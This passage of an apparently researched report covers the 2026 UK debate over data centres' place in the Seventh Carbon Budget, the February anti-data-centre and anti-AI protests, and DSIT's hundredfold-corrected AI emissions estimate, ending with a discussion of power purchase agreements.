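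In January, Toby Perkins, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee, asked if Miliband had discussed with the Climate Change Committee whether its projections included data centres' energy use. The climate minister, Katie White, replied on 2 February that Miliband regularly discussed a wide range of issues with the committee and that the government would choose its own pathway, according to Parallel Parliament's *Carbon Emissions* (2026).

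Perkins then wrote to Miliband. Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2026) records his complaint that White "did not answer the question". He asked whether and how the government had accounted for data centres. He also asked for its projections of their emissions and any plans to reduce them. Parliament's website dates the letter to 11 January, but this must be a mistake for February, because Perkins was complaining about an answer from 2 February.

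### What was "inherently uncertain"

Miliband replied on 20 February. The committee published his reply, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2026), on 27 February, the first day of the protests, and opened an inquiry into data centres the same day.

He told Perkins that the government's modelling did include data centres, in its projection of overall electricity demand. He added that their future demand "remains inherently uncertain" and that the modelling for the Seventh Carbon Budget would "test a range of trajectories", according to Data Centre Review's *MPs launch inquiry into data centres’ environmental footprint*. He argued that emissions would matter less as the power supply became cleaner.

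The BBC reported that Miliband had called the impact of data centres on the net zero effort "inherently uncertain", and its headline applied the word to their climate impact. He had applied it to how much electricity they would use. Uncertainty about electricity use also makes emissions uncertain, because emissions are electricity use multiplied by carbon intensity. But Miliband argued that carbon intensity was falling, so even a large error in the demand forecast would have a limited effect.

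Donald Campbell of Foxglove thought that Miliband was contradicting himself by calling the impact uncertain while saying that the government had already taken it into account. The two statements can be consistent, because forecasters routinely account for uncertainty by trying high and low figures. But Miliband gave Perkins no figures. He said only that the demand projection reflected "broader economic trends", and such a projection could easily miss a sudden boom in one industry. By his own account, the government had yet to test the range of possibilities.

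The Climate Change Committee told the BBC that ministers had not asked it for advice on data centres, Global Government Forum reported. It said its carbon budget already assumed a large rise in national electricity use. But much of that rise is for electric cars and heat pumps, which cut emissions by replacing petrol and gas, while a new data centre usually does not replace an existing source of emissions.

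Claire Coutinho, the Conservative shadow energy secretary, said that keeping data centres out of Britain to meet domestic targets would do nothing to tackle climate change and would make people poorer. She has a point about computing that could be done in any country. UK carbon budgets leave out emissions from goods and services produced abroad, so moving a data centre to a country with dirtier electricity would lower the emissions Britain counts but raise global emissions. The government is still legally bound to meet the targets, even if they measure the wrong thing.

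### The budget becomes law without an answer

In March the MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee published their own report, *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). They described the Climate Change Committee's recommended level as technically credible. Their section on data centres was less than a page long.

On 1 June, answering a question about an earlier carbon budget, Shanks repeated that growth in data centre demand was "inherently uncertain" and said the government would continue to test a range of possibilities. The next day, Miliband (2026) laid the draft Seventh Carbon Budget before Parliament. It limits emissions to 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent over the five years, about 87% below 1990 levels. The Climate Change Committee had recommended the same limit 16 months earlier, so the argument over data centres had not changed it.

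It is unclear whether the government ran the tests that Miliband had promised. It published a long impact assessment with the draft. In *Q&A*, Evans (2026) described the alternative assumptions that officials had tried, including higher and lower fuel prices and technology costs, less carbon capture, and fewer electric vehicles and heat pumps, but did not list data centre growth among them.

The MPs had a chance to ask White when she appeared before them on 15 June. The transcript, the Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), shows that Perkins listed data centres among the committee's big concerns and said they would come to them in more detail, but they never did. In 60 questions, the MPs spent far more time on electric cars. White called data centres a growth opportunity and suggested putting them where Britain has surplus electricity. She also said that speculative projects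 often produced figures that turned out too high. When asked about the main risks to the budget, she named home insulation and farming.

The House of Lords voted by 61 to 60 on 23 June to express regret about the budget, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The peers' complaints were about energy prices, renewables and meat, and did not mention data centres. The Commons approved the budget the next day by 238 votes to 94, according to CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*.

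Researchers at CETEx, a centre at the London School of Economics, told the MPs' new inquiry that leaving data centres out of the Climate Change Committee's advice was "a material omission". CETEx's *UK Data Centres* (2026) estimates that data centre emissions in 2035 alone could equal 35% of the carbon budget for 2040 in its highest scenario. If the 35% is a share of the budget's yearly average of 107 million tonnes, it comes to about 37 million tonnes. Data centres would have to use more than 90 TWh of gas-fired electricity to emit that much. NESO's highest figure for their electricity use in 2050, from all sources, is 71 TWh. The scenario is extreme, but CETEx's criticism of the advice does not depend on it.

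The government still has to publish a plan for meeting the budget. White told the MPs that this usually takes up to 18 months, which would mean publication by the end of 2027, but her officials would not commit to a date. The plan is ministers' next chance to say how much electricity they expect data centres to use, and what else would have to change if data centres use more.

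## The protests of 27 and 28 February 2026

The Environmental Audit Committee published Miliband's letter at 9 a.m. on Friday 27 February. That morning, campaigners gathered outside his department in London for one of six protests that Global Action Plan coordinated over two days. The others were in Iver, Brick Lane, Potters Bar, North Ockendon and the streets around King's Cross. Campaigners in Scotland arranged two public teach-ins for the following week.

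Owen Espley, who runs Global Action Plan's data centre campaign, said in Computer Weekly's *UK to see weekend protests against ‘dirty datacentres’* that communities fighting hyperscale data centres would be acting together for the first time. He wanted them to swap skills and learn how to use the planning system.

National news outlets mostly covered the protests before they happened. Reuters and The Ecologist's *Hyperscale data centre protests* (2026) quoted the same prepared statements, which are good evidence of what people wanted but not of who turned up. The organiser, Global Action Plan, gave the fullest account of the events in *Campaigners unite to stop dirty Data Centres* (2026), dated 4 March. Local journalists also covered Potters Bar and North Ockendon, and several writers joined the march in London.

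Global Action Plan listed twelve supporting organisations. Friends of the Earth, Foxglove, Global Justice Now, Biofuel Watch, Corporate Europe Observatory and the London Mining Network campaign nationally or internationally. Pull the Plug is a new group that opposes big technology companies' control of AI, and Action to Protect Rural Scotland (APRS) is a countryside charity. The other four were local: the Havering and Hillingdon branches of Friends of the Earth, and residents' groups from Iver Heath and North Ockendon. Campaigners from Brick Lane and Potters Bar also took part but were not listed.

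### The energy department and Iver

The protesters outside the energy department objected that the government was changing the planning system to approve data centres faster before it had tested how much electricity the centres might use. Miliband was telling MPs that he had yet to do this testing. This was a better argument than the one based on the 50 GW in the grid queue, because it holds however much of the queue developers build.

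In Iver, members of the Iver Heath Residents Association held a flash mob with support from Friends of the Earth in neighbouring Hillingdon. One placard read "No Dirty DCs 4 Theivers", a pun on the local villages' name, "the Ivers". The residents were protesting about the number of hyperscale data centres in the area as well as the one at Woodlands Park, which was still the subject of a lawsuit. Ministers had already approved another at Court Lane.

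### Homes or servers on Brick Lane

On Brick Lane in east London, protesters objected to a data centre taking land that could be used for housing. The owners of the Truman Brewery, a large former brewery, wanted to redevelop it with offices, shops and a data centre. Members of the campaign group Save Brick Lane went to the data centre plot with handmade placards calling for homes instead. Earlier in February, a spokesperson for the group had told the Hackney Citizen (2026) that the data centre would be "a big metal box with few employees". The group said the developers were offering 44 homes, only six of them for social rent, the cheapest kind of rented housing.

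Three of its campaigners, Moberly, Kow and Mia, pointed out in *The Debate* that the borough's new local plan indicates room for 95 homes on the data centre plot and another 250 on the rest of the brewery site. By those figures, the data centre plot accounts for little more than a quarter of the housing the campaigners wanted, and dropping the data centre would not provide the other 250 homes. Save Brick Lane itself says that 87% of the ten-acre site would go to offices and other commercial uses.

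Moberly and his colleagues also argued that the data centre would mainly serve high-frequency traders, who can make millions from a millisecond's advantage. If so, the data centre has a better reason to be near the City of London than an AI training campus has to be in the Green Belt. The dispute on Brick Lane was about who should benefit from scarce land and had little to do with the climate.

### The exhibition in Potters Bar

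Equinix, an American data centre operator, was holding a two-day exhibition of its plans at Dame Alice Owen's School in Potters Bar, north of London. Members of Save 85 Acres of Greenbelt in Potters Bar stood outside and encouraged visitors to question the company. Nick Jones (2026) named four of the protesters in *US tech firm reveals more about its plans*, an article for the Barnet Society, a local civic group. One of them, Ros Naylor, said that the campus would spoil fields where residents walk, cycle and ride on 11 public rights of way. Equinix said it would keep and improve the paths.

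Equinix planned four buildings on the 85 acres, beside the M25. It said the £3.9 billion campus would create 2,500 construction jobs and 200 permanent ones, and pay £18 million a year in business rates. The campus would have a power supply of 250 MW, so 200 permanent jobs would be less than one per megawatt, much like at Blyth. Jones wrote that 250 MW could run about 200,000 homes, which is probably too low. At the one-third load factor of today's data centres, the campus would use as much electricity as about 270,000 typical homes, and at full capacity as much as about 800,000.

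The protest came a year after Hertsmere Borough Council had approved the scheme in outline. Equinix had since taken it over and was preparing a detailed application. Simon Rhodes, a county councillor who joined the protest, told Jones that the group had checked with around 1,500 nearby households and found none that knew about the plans. The group had registered 950 objections since January. Residents could still influence the detailed design, but the time to oppose a data centre on those fields had been before the outline approval, when, by Rhodes's account, hardly anyone nearby had heard of it.

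### The field at North Ockendon

On Saturday morning, residents and Havering Friends of the Earth protested beside farmland in North Ockendon, a village on the eastern edge of London in the borough of Havering. The developer Digital Reef wanted to build a 600 MW data centre campus on this Green Belt land, with up to 400,000 square metres of buildings, according to *Green Belt at Risk* (2026), an article by ELF, a legal charity that was helping the residents. One resident told The Havering Daily that they had bought their house "because it was quiet and out in the green fields" (*Not Here*, 2026).

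Havering Council planned to use a Local Development Order, which grants planning permission in advance for a defined kind of development in a defined area. Global Action Plan said residents feared they would have only 30 days to respond to more than 2,700 pages of documents. The Havering Daily reported that the consultation was already open, but the council's planning committee did not consider whether to start it until 3 March. The consultation ran for 33 days, from 6 March to 7 April, according to Havering Council's *Havering Local Planning Authority opens consultation on proposed LDO* (2026). Reading all the documents in that time would have meant reading about 80 pages a day.

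Ian Pirie, the coordinator of Havering Friends of the Earth, expected eight to ten years of construction noise and doubted that the area had enough water for cooling. The developer proposed to use some of the waste heat in indoor "vertical farms", but Pirie did not see how they could make up for the loss of so much farmland. He also worried that the council, which was short of money, saw the data centre as a source of income.

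The council answered in *Havering Local Planning Authority to seek approval for consultation on proposed LDO* (2026) that its planning authority runs the process independently of the rest of the council. That may be true of the planning officers. But ELF describes the council as the developer's partner in the project, and the council's own planning committee would decide whether to adopt the order, so Pirie had reason to worry even if every officer behaved properly.

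### The March Against the Machines

The biggest protest was about AI in general. Pull The Plug's *March Against The Machines* (2026) invited people to meet at noon on Saturday outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road. They marched through King's Cross, stopping for speeches outside Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished at a church with a hot meal and an "assembly", where they discussed AI in small groups.

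Pull the Plug was only a few months old. Its founders were Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Its main partner was PauseAI, which wants to stop the development of the most advanced AI until someone knows how to make it safe.

About 300 people marched. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, estimated 300 at the peak in *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Pull the Plug told the site that 500 had come over the whole day, including the assembly. PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300" that evening. Lloyd Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a mocking account for *The Spectator*, counted 100 people at the opening rally.

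In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer described marching with "thousands", far more than the other accounts reported. Salleh (2026), in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*, reposted another Extinction Rebellion text that put the crowd at nearly 300.

Global Action Plan accurately wrote that "hundreds" marched, but gave no figures for the other protests. Its photographs and the local reports show small groups at those. The march probably accounted for most of the people who protested that weekend, and many of them had come because of other concerns about AI. Transformer's reporter met picture-book illustrators who feared that AI would replace them and a computing graduate worried about human extinction. She also found that marchers often brought up data centres and their water use. When a passer-by asked the Extinction Rebellion volunteer what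 she feared most about AI, she started with data centres because warfare and surveillance were harder to explain to a stranger.

PauseAI called the February march the largest protest ever to focus on AI. A PauseAI demonstration the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people. A larger PauseAI rally followed on 21 November, drawing about 1,000 people, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Mills also reported "hundreds" at a second March Against the Machines on 5 December.

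### The Scottish teach-ins

APRS and Global Justice Now scheduled an introduction to data centres for 2 March and a session on big tech, climate change and planning law for 5 March. Data Centre Review's *Action to Protect Rural Scotland calls for data centre moratorium* (2026) reported that speakers at APRS's events would include Donald Campbell of Foxglove and Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group in Virginia, which has the most data centres in the world. APRS also published a map of the hyperscale data centres planned in Scotland, with links to the planning documents and to local groups.

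Kat Jones, the director of APRS, said that all the data centres on the map would "more than double Scotland's energy use". Global Justice Now's *Stop the data centre rollout in Scotland* says they would more than double the country's peak demand. These claims are very different because energy use includes the petrol in cars and the gas in boilers, and a data centre's share of it depends on its load factor. Global Justice Now's version is more believable, but it assumes that developers will build everything they have proposed, including schemes they have not yet formally applied to build.

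On 5 March Stop Climate Chaos Scotland (2026), a coalition that includes APRS, wrote to John Swinney, Scotland's First Minister, to complain that the Scottish Government's draft climate plan left out the electricity that the proposed data centres would need. The MP Toby Perkins had raised much the same concern with Miliband about the UK's plans.

### What the protesters wanted

All these groups thought data centres, or AI, were growing too fast, but their demands would lead to different results. Global Action Plan's chief executive, Sonja Graham, asked for "tight, legally binding environmental standards" in Sustainability Online's *UK activist groups to protest against data centre expansion*. Developers who met such standards could keep building.

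Leigh Tugwood of the Iver Heath Residents Association wanted a moratorium on all future hyperscale data centres until there had been an informed debate and a public inquiry. He also wanted communities to design and own the process by which developers consult them. Global Action Plan did not call for a moratorium in its publicity for the protests, but had adopted the idea by April. Action to Protect Rural Scotland wanted hyperscale AI data centres stopped until environmental impact assessments (EIAs) were compulsory for them and the Scottish Government had assessed their effects on communities. Its moratorium could therefore end once ministers had completed specific tasks. Tugwood's conditions are vaguer, because a government and a residents' association could disagree for years about whether a debate had been informed.

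Pull the Plug called on the government to pay for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and decide how Britain should use AI. The government would have to carry out their decisions. An assembly might well vote for more data centres. PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in developing advanced AI. Such a pause would probably reduce the need for new training sites, but companies would still want data centres to run the models they already have.

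The London Mining Network objected to the mining of materials for data centres. Jake Simms, its just transition coordinator, told The Ecologist that demand for copper, aluminium and silicon was driving a mining boom that caused water shortages, ruined ecosystems and led to violence against Indigenous people. He wanted communities near mines to have the right to refuse them.

Servers, cables and cooling equipment contain a lot of metal, and British planning decisions rarely consider where it comes from. But Simms did not say how much of the boom was due to data centres, let alone British ones. Electric cars, power lines and wind farms need the same metals. A British moratorium would also do little for people near a mine if companies put the same servers in another country. His argument better supports rules on what technology companies may buy, which would apply wherever they build.

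### The letter of 5 February

The most detailed demands came three weeks before the protests. On 5 February, Foxglove, Global Action Plan, Friends of the Earth, Global Justice Now, the Green Web Foundation and Opportunity Green wrote to Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary. The government was drafting a National Policy Statement (NPS) on data centres, which would set the criteria for ministers' decisions on data centres that count as nationally significant infrastructure. The six organisations made three requests in the letter, which Foxglove published as *Data centres National Policy Statement and environmental impact* (2026).

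They wanted a framework for judging the cumulative impact of data centres, so that the government would have to assess whether new hyperscale sites fit within the carbon budgets and local water supplies. This would fill a gap, because no single data centre will exceed a national carbon budget by itself. The organisations cited Google's planned data centre in Essex, which would add 568,727 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year, according to the company's planning documents. This one site would account for about 0.5% of the yearly average under the Seventh Carbon Budget, and the organisations put the number of proposed data centres at between 100 and 200.

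They also wanted every data centre developer to carry out a full EIA covering "Scope 1, 2 and 3" emissions, which come from the site itself (its diesel generators, for example), the electricity it buys, and its supply chain. They specified that the EIA must count the power used by the computers and their cooling, which was the point in dispute at Iver. Supply-chain emissions would include some from mining, but would not account for the violence or water shortages that Simms described.

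The last and strictest request was that developers prove a data centre would not increase the UK's emissions or worsen local water shortages. They would have to build or pay for enough new renewable generation and storage to power the site completely at all times, and the power would have to be local. Certificates from existing wind farms would not count, nor would a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long contract for a generator's output, unless it led to new capacity.

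The rule on new capacity makes sense. If a data centre signs a contract with an existing wind farm, the company can call its electricity green, but the wind farm's previous customers have to get theirs elsewhere, and total emissions may still rise.

Matching a data centre's electricity use with local power in every hour is much harder. A 1 GW campus running at full capacity would need about 2.5 GW of wind turbines to match its use over a year, if they averaged 40% of their capacity. It would also need enough storage to get through a calm week. Few sites near London have that much wind or solar power available nearby, so the rule would work much like a ban in most of the places where people protested.

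The organisations also excluded nuclear power, although nuclear stations emit very little carbon. Some London marchers also disliked it, and Evans heard boos when a speaker said that AI would lead to more nuclear power. But in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, another participant objected to a speaker who treated nuclear-powered data centres as obviously bad. People have other reasons to oppose nuclear power, such as cost and waste, but a rule meant only to prevent extra emissions would allow it.

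The organisations suggested that the requirements could apply only to data centres with a capacity above a threshold of between 500 kW and 1 MW. The average data centre operating in Britain has a capacity of 12 MW, so the requirements would still cover many ordinary data centres as well as hyperscale ones.

An NPS was also a weak way to impose such rules, because it governs only projects that ministers decide. The organisations themselves quoted techUK as saying that developers would be able to "opt in" to that route, so a developer who disliked the conditions could apply to the local council instead. Councils may take an NPS into account, but the government would have to change the EIA regulations to make an EIA compulsory for every data centre.

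### The government's reply

The government accepted none of the three requests at the time. According to ITPro's *Environmental campaigners call on UK gov to enforce stricter data center emissions*, a spokesperson said data centres would "increasingly be powered by renewables" and that the planning system already took water scarcity into account. The spokesperson gave no date or percentage for the renewables.

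On the first day of the protests, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan gave a written answer to an MP's question about the environmental impact of data centres. He said that planning and environmental rules already "require assessment" of their energy and water use, and that the same would apply when ministers decided applications for the largest sites. This was only partly true, because a data centre can be screened out of a full environmental impact assessment, as had happened at Iver.

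### Industry promises and the "backyard" charge

Data centre companies and their advisers mostly talked about being good neighbours. Brad Johnson of Bentley Systems, which makes infrastructure design software, told Computer Weekly that people in the industry were asking how to acquire a "social licence", meaning acceptance by people living nearby, on top of formal permission from a council. He recommended showing residents detailed plans and data early, instead of putting up a big fence and leaving them to guess. That would have helped in Potters Bar, where residents say they heard about the scheme only after the outline decision. It would not satisfy Tugwood, who wanted residents to have control over the process.

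Reuters mentioned OpenAI's promise to write a community plan for each site in Stargate, its $500 billion programme of AI data centres. OpenAI had announced the plans on 20 January and said it would pay its own way on energy so that its sites did not raise local electricity prices, according to Reuters' *OpenAI unveils plan to keep data-center energy costs in check* (2026). OpenAI's *Stargate Community* said that "community input and local concerns" would drive each plan.

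OpenAI's promise that its data centres would not raise local electricity prices had little to do with the British protests, except that the march started outside OpenAI's office. The sites named in The Decoder's *OpenAI promises AI data centers won't raise local electricity prices* (2026) were in American states such as Texas and New Mexico. Greystoke, Equinix, Digital Reef and the owners of the Truman Brewery had not made the promise. It mainly concerned electricity bills, while the local groups were protesting about land, housing and water.

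Seamus Dunne, who runs the data centre company Digital Realty in the UK and Ireland, was blunter. He agreed that operators had to be good neighbours, but told Computer Weekly that some of the protests he had read about were "really about 'not in my backyard'". He argued that because people want digital services, they have to accept the buildings that provide them. People who accept that something is needed but want it built somewhere else are usually called NIMBYs, a label Tugwood had rejected in his statement before the protests: "We are not Hi-Tech NIMBYs by any means". He said that residents welcomed the benefits of IT but thought the government was pushing data centres through without enough scrutiny.

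Dunne had a point about some of the local protests. When Andrew Rosindell, the Reform UK MP for Romford, visited North Ockendon in March, residents told him that many of them objected to the data centre's size and location, not to a data centre as such (The Havering Daily, *"Completely The Wrong Place" Romford MP Attacks Plans For Massive Data Centre*, 2026). In Potters Bar, Fleur Albrecht told UnHerd (2026) that her group opposed the "fast-track destruction of the Green Belt" and what it meant for anyone who thought nearby land was protected.

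But the planning system exists to decide where things are built, and the Green Belt is national policy. Someone who bought a house beside protected fields can reasonably ask why the protection no longer applies. Dunne's argument that the country needs a digital economy is also a weak reason to put an AI training site in a particular field in Hertfordshire or Havering, because most training can happen abroad.

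The charge fits the wider campaign badly. Tugwood wanted a nationwide halt to hyperscale data centres, and the signatories of the February letter wanted the same rules for every site. APRS accepted data centres that serve Scottish businesses and researchers but wanted to stop much larger ones for global AI companies. The Scottish Government says it supports "green data centres", but APRS complained that the government had never defined the term. Data Centre Review, an industry publication, thought companies should stop fighting APRS on this and agree a definition they could keep to.

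## The corrected emissions estimate, March and April 2026

When Miliband told MPs in February that data centres' future electricity demand was "inherently uncertain", another department, DSIT, had already published an estimate of the emissions. In July 2025 it calculated that AI computing in the UK would emit between 0.025 and 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (MtCO2) in 2035. Its *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025), the technical document behind its roadmap, put this at less than 0.05% of the UK's projected emissions and compared the higher figure to the yearly emissions of about 23,600 households.

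DSIT had combined three levels of AI demand with three speeds of cleaning up the grid, and its highest estimate for all AI computing in Britain was 0.142 Mt. That was only a quarter of what Google expected its planned data centre in Essex alone to emit. If the estimate had been right, the campaigners would have had no serious climate argument.

### Carbon Brief's test

On 23 March 2026 Carbon Brief, a climate news and analysis site, checked the estimate with simple arithmetic based on carbon intensity, the grams of CO2 emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. Gas power stations emit about 400 g per kWh, while wind, solar and nuclear plants emit almost nothing as they run.

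DSIT's high scenario had 11.2 GW of AI computing in 2035. Carbon Brief assumed a load factor of 90%, which gives about 88 TWh a year (11.2 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.9). Dividing 0.142 Mt by 88 TWh gives 1.6 g per kWh. The government aims for the grid to emit less than 50 g per kWh in 2030, a limit about 30 times as high. Yet DSIT had described this scenario as pessimistic about the grid.

At 1.6 g per kWh, gas could supply only 0.4% of the data centres' electricity, enough to run them for about 35 hours a year. The table shows their annual emissions with other supplies, assuming everything except the gas is carbon-free.

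| Electricity supply | Carbon intensity | 11.2 GW of AI computing (88 TWh) | 21.8 GW of data centres (172 TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by DSIT's 2025 estimate | 1.6 g/kWh | 0.14 Mt | 0.3 Mt |
| 5% gas | 20 g/kWh | 1.8 Mt | 3.4 Mt |
| Grid at the limit of the 2030 aim | 50 g/kWh | 4.4 Mt | 8.6 Mt |
| All gas | 400 g/kWh | 35 Mt | 69 Mt |

The 21.8 GW is today's 1.8 GW plus the 20 GW of supposedly committed projects.

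Carbon Brief's headline, that emissions could be "hundreds of times" higher than thought, relies on the cases with a lot of gas, but nobody plans to run every British data centre on gas. The 5% case is more damaging to DSIT because it assumes that almost nothing goes wrong. Clean Power 2030 allows up to 5% of generation to come from gas and other unclean sources. If the government hit that target and the grid then stayed the same until 2035, AI data centres would still emit 12 times DSIT's highest estimate.

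A load factor of 90% is much higher than the one-third typical of today's data centres, but the choice makes little difference to the test. At a one-third load factor, the 11.2 GW would use about 33 TWh and DSIT's estimate would imply 4.3 g per kWh, still less than a tenth of the 2030 aim. The load factor matters more for the large totals, such as the all-gas estimate, which would fall from 35 Mt to 13 Mt.

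In other ways, Carbon Brief's totals may be too low. DSIT's 11.2 GW covers the power needed to run the computers but not to cool them. Carbon Brief also counted only the emissions from generating electricity. *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres* (Vanderbauwhede, 2026) used global growth scenarios to model the emissions from making servers and constructing data centres as well, and found that these were a considerable part of the total.

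DSIT declined to explain its analysis to Carbon Brief. After the site contacted the department, it deleted the estimate and posted a notice that it was updating its modelling. Campaigners found the old number hard to believe, and O'Brien (2026) wrote in *The Government got data centre emissions wrong*, a column for the industry publication Data Centre Review, that it "should already have raised eyebrows in Whitehall".

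### The replacement

On 20 April DSIT published a new estimate that AI computing would emit 34 to 123 Mt over the ten years from 2025 to 2035, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the UK's projected emissions in that period. That is an average of 3.4 to 12.3 Mt a year.

The consultancy Cambridge Econometrics helped DSIT with the model. It starts with McKinsey's forecast of demand for AI computing and works out how many GPUs would meet it. It converts the GPUs into electricity use and multiplies that by the grid's carbon intensity, which changes from year to year. It also includes emissions from making the hardware and constructing the buildings. DSIT ran four scenarios:

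| Scenario | AI computing in 2035 | The grid |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.0 GW | Follows the Climate Change Committee's path, roughly in line with the aim of below 50 g/kWh by 2030 |
| Medium | 7.2 GW | Follows the energy department's standard projections |
| High with decarbonisation | 11.2 GW, with more efficient cooling and networking | Same as in the low scenario |
| High | 11.2 GW | Follows NESO's "Falling Short" scenario, in which the UK misses net zero in 2050 |

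DSIT wrote that if Clean Power 2030 succeeds, emissions should be towards the bottom of the range. But a clean grid would not by itself cut them to 34 Mt, because the low scenario also assumes the lowest demand for AI. In McKinsey's low forecast, the UK needs 5.1 GW of computing of all kinds in 2030, less than the 6 GW that ministers want for AI alone. Emissions would therefore reach the bottom of the range only if the government missed its own target for data centres. The scenario with high demand and a clean grid is closer to what ministers hope for, but DSIT gave its total only in a chart.

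The top of the range may overstate emissions in Britain, because DSIT based it on how much AI computing Britain would want, not on how much developers would build. McKinsey's highest supply forecast is 8.2 GW of AI capacity in 2035, well short of the 11.2 GW in the high scenario.

The new estimate passes Carbon Brief's test because it doesn't require an almost perfectly clean grid. If all 11.2 GW ran at a 90% load factor for ten years, 123 Mt would come to about 140 g per kWh. The true figure must be higher, because AI capacity is far below 11.2 GW at the start of the decade, but that figure also includes emissions from making the hardware.

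The model still leaves out the mining of critical minerals and the disposal of old hardware, because of a lack of data, according to DSIT. It also leaves out ordinary computing, which McKinsey expected to need another 2.4 GW in 2035. Because the model applies the grid's carbon intensity to all the electricity, it would underestimate emissions from any site that burned gas in its own turbines.

DSIT's total includes emissions from making hardware. Most AI chips are made in Asia, and emissions from those factories do not count towards UK carbon budgets, yet DSIT compared its total with the UK's projected emissions. It did not say how much of the total came from hardware. It also used "indirect" emissions to mean those from power generation in the main text, but those from construction and hardware in the explanation of the model. The 0.9% to 3.4% range is therefore only a rough guide to the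 share of the carbon budgets that AI would use.

CETEx, the LSE centre whose highest scenario was 37 Mt, separately estimated emissions from all data centres in 2035. In *Submission to the UK government consultation*, Matikainen and Chanda (2026) assumed in their central case that developers would build half of the 20 GW of committed projects, and estimated emissions of about 12 Mt a year, as much as the UK's shipping or its waste sector. At a 90% load factor, 12 Mt from 10 GW would be about 150 g per kWh, three times the government's aim for 2030. Even their central case therefore rests on fairly pessimistic assumptions about the electricity supply, partly because it includes some on-site gas. They described their figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

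### How large the correction was

Some headlines put the increase at 136,000%, a figure obtained by dividing the new minimum, 34 Mt, by the old minimum, 0.025 Mt. But the 34 Mt covers ten years, and DSIT had presented the 0.025 Mt as one year's emissions.

Dividing the new totals by ten gives a fairer comparison. The minimum rises from 0.025 to 3.4 Mt a year, by a factor of 136, and the maximum from 0.142 to 12.3 Mt, by a factor of 87. This is still approximate, because it compares 2035 alone with the average of a decade, and DSIT expected emissions to be falling by 2035 as the grid became cleaner.

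Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* explained the difference between the two periods and put the increase at around 100-fold. Bambridge (2026), in *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold*, made the same calculation for Politico. An AI-generated summary on the AI incident-tracking website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *UK Government Underestimates AI Data Center Carbon Emissions by Over 100-Fold* (2026), repeated the mistake by describing both 0.142 Mt and 123 Mt as totals for the next decade, which would make the increase 866-fold.

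In its list of corrections, DSIT attributed the change to "new analysis" (*Compute Evidence Annex*, 2026). A chart in the July 2025 document suggests a simpler explanation. Its title gives the period as 2025 to 2035, and its vertical axis is labelled "Thousands CO2" and runs to 160,000. If the axis meant thousands of tonnes, the highest bar showed about 142,000 thousand tonnes, or 142 Mt, over the decade. Someone may have read it as 142,000 tonnes, which is 0.142 Mt.

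In that case, the original model had produced a range of about 25 to 142 Mt for the ten years, much like the 34 to 123 Mt of April 2026. The jump would be mostly a unit error, and officials' view of AI's emissions would hardly have changed. DSIT has not confirmed this, but it is hard to see how else a pessimistic scenario could have produced 1.6 g per kWh.

A mistake of this size should not have lasted eight months in a document supporting a major policy. Tim Squirrell of Foxglove complained that the government had not done "even the most basic arithmetic", according to *Climate impact of AI vastly underestimated amid warning over data centres*, a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner. The government declined to comment on the record.

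The April range seems to have remained the official estimate. DSIT had not updated the roadmap again by late August. Shanks's answer to an MP on 1 June, recorded by Parallel Parliament, contained no new figure either.

### How a data centre buys clean power

Ministers and the industry reply that data centres do not have to emit much, because they can run on clean power. After Carbon Brief's analysis, a government spokesperson said that the AI Growth Zones were in areas with access to clean power. Data centre companies mostly cite power purchase agreements (PPAs).

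These long contracts for a generator's output usually set the price in advance and let the company count the wind farm's output as its own. The electricity normally still goes into the grid, and the data centre draws the same mix as everyone else nearby. Under the usual accounting rules, the company can report its emissions on a "market basis", which reflects the power it has paid for, or on a "location basis", which reflects the grid it uses. O'Brien reported that the operators Equinix and Kao Data claim 100% renewable power on a market basis.

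Such a claim can be accurate even if the contract has not reduced emissions. A contract with an existing wind farm adds no clean power, as the campaigners recognised in their February letter, but a contract with a new one may. Nearly all of a wind farm's costs come before it sells any electricity, and lenders may refuse to finance one whose income depends on volatile market prices. If they lend because of a PPA, the data centre has added clean power to the grid. But a new wind farm is not proof of this, because the developer might have built it anyway with a government price guarantee or another buyer.

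Katie Davies of techUK told Carbon Brief that data centres contribute to "additionality" by unlocking carbon-free capacity "that might not otherwise come online". Her colleague Matt Evans gave the Environmental Audit Committee an example on 10 June 2026. He said power purchase agreements with the data centre sector underpin about 60% of Moray West, an 800 MW wind farm off the Scottish coast that opened in 2025 (transcript, *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK*, 2026).

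If Moray West averages 40% of its capacity, 60% of its output is about 1.7 TWh a year, more than a third of what the metered data centres in Great Britain used in 2024. Evans did not say whether the wind farm would have gone ahead without those contracts, although they probably made it easier to finance.

Perkins objected that wind farms help the climate only when they replace fossil fuels, and that Britain loses this benefit if it has to build them to supply data centres. He is right if the wind farm would have been built anyway, because without the data centre its output would have replaced gas. If the data centre's contract caused the wind farm to be built, the new supply roughly cancels out the new demand, though data centres may still compete with other users for turbines, grid connections and engineers.

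In the November 2026 edition of the Commons Library's briefing, Clark and colleagues point out that some studies have questioned whether power purchase agreements (PPAs) help to decarbonise electricity.

### How much clean power, and when

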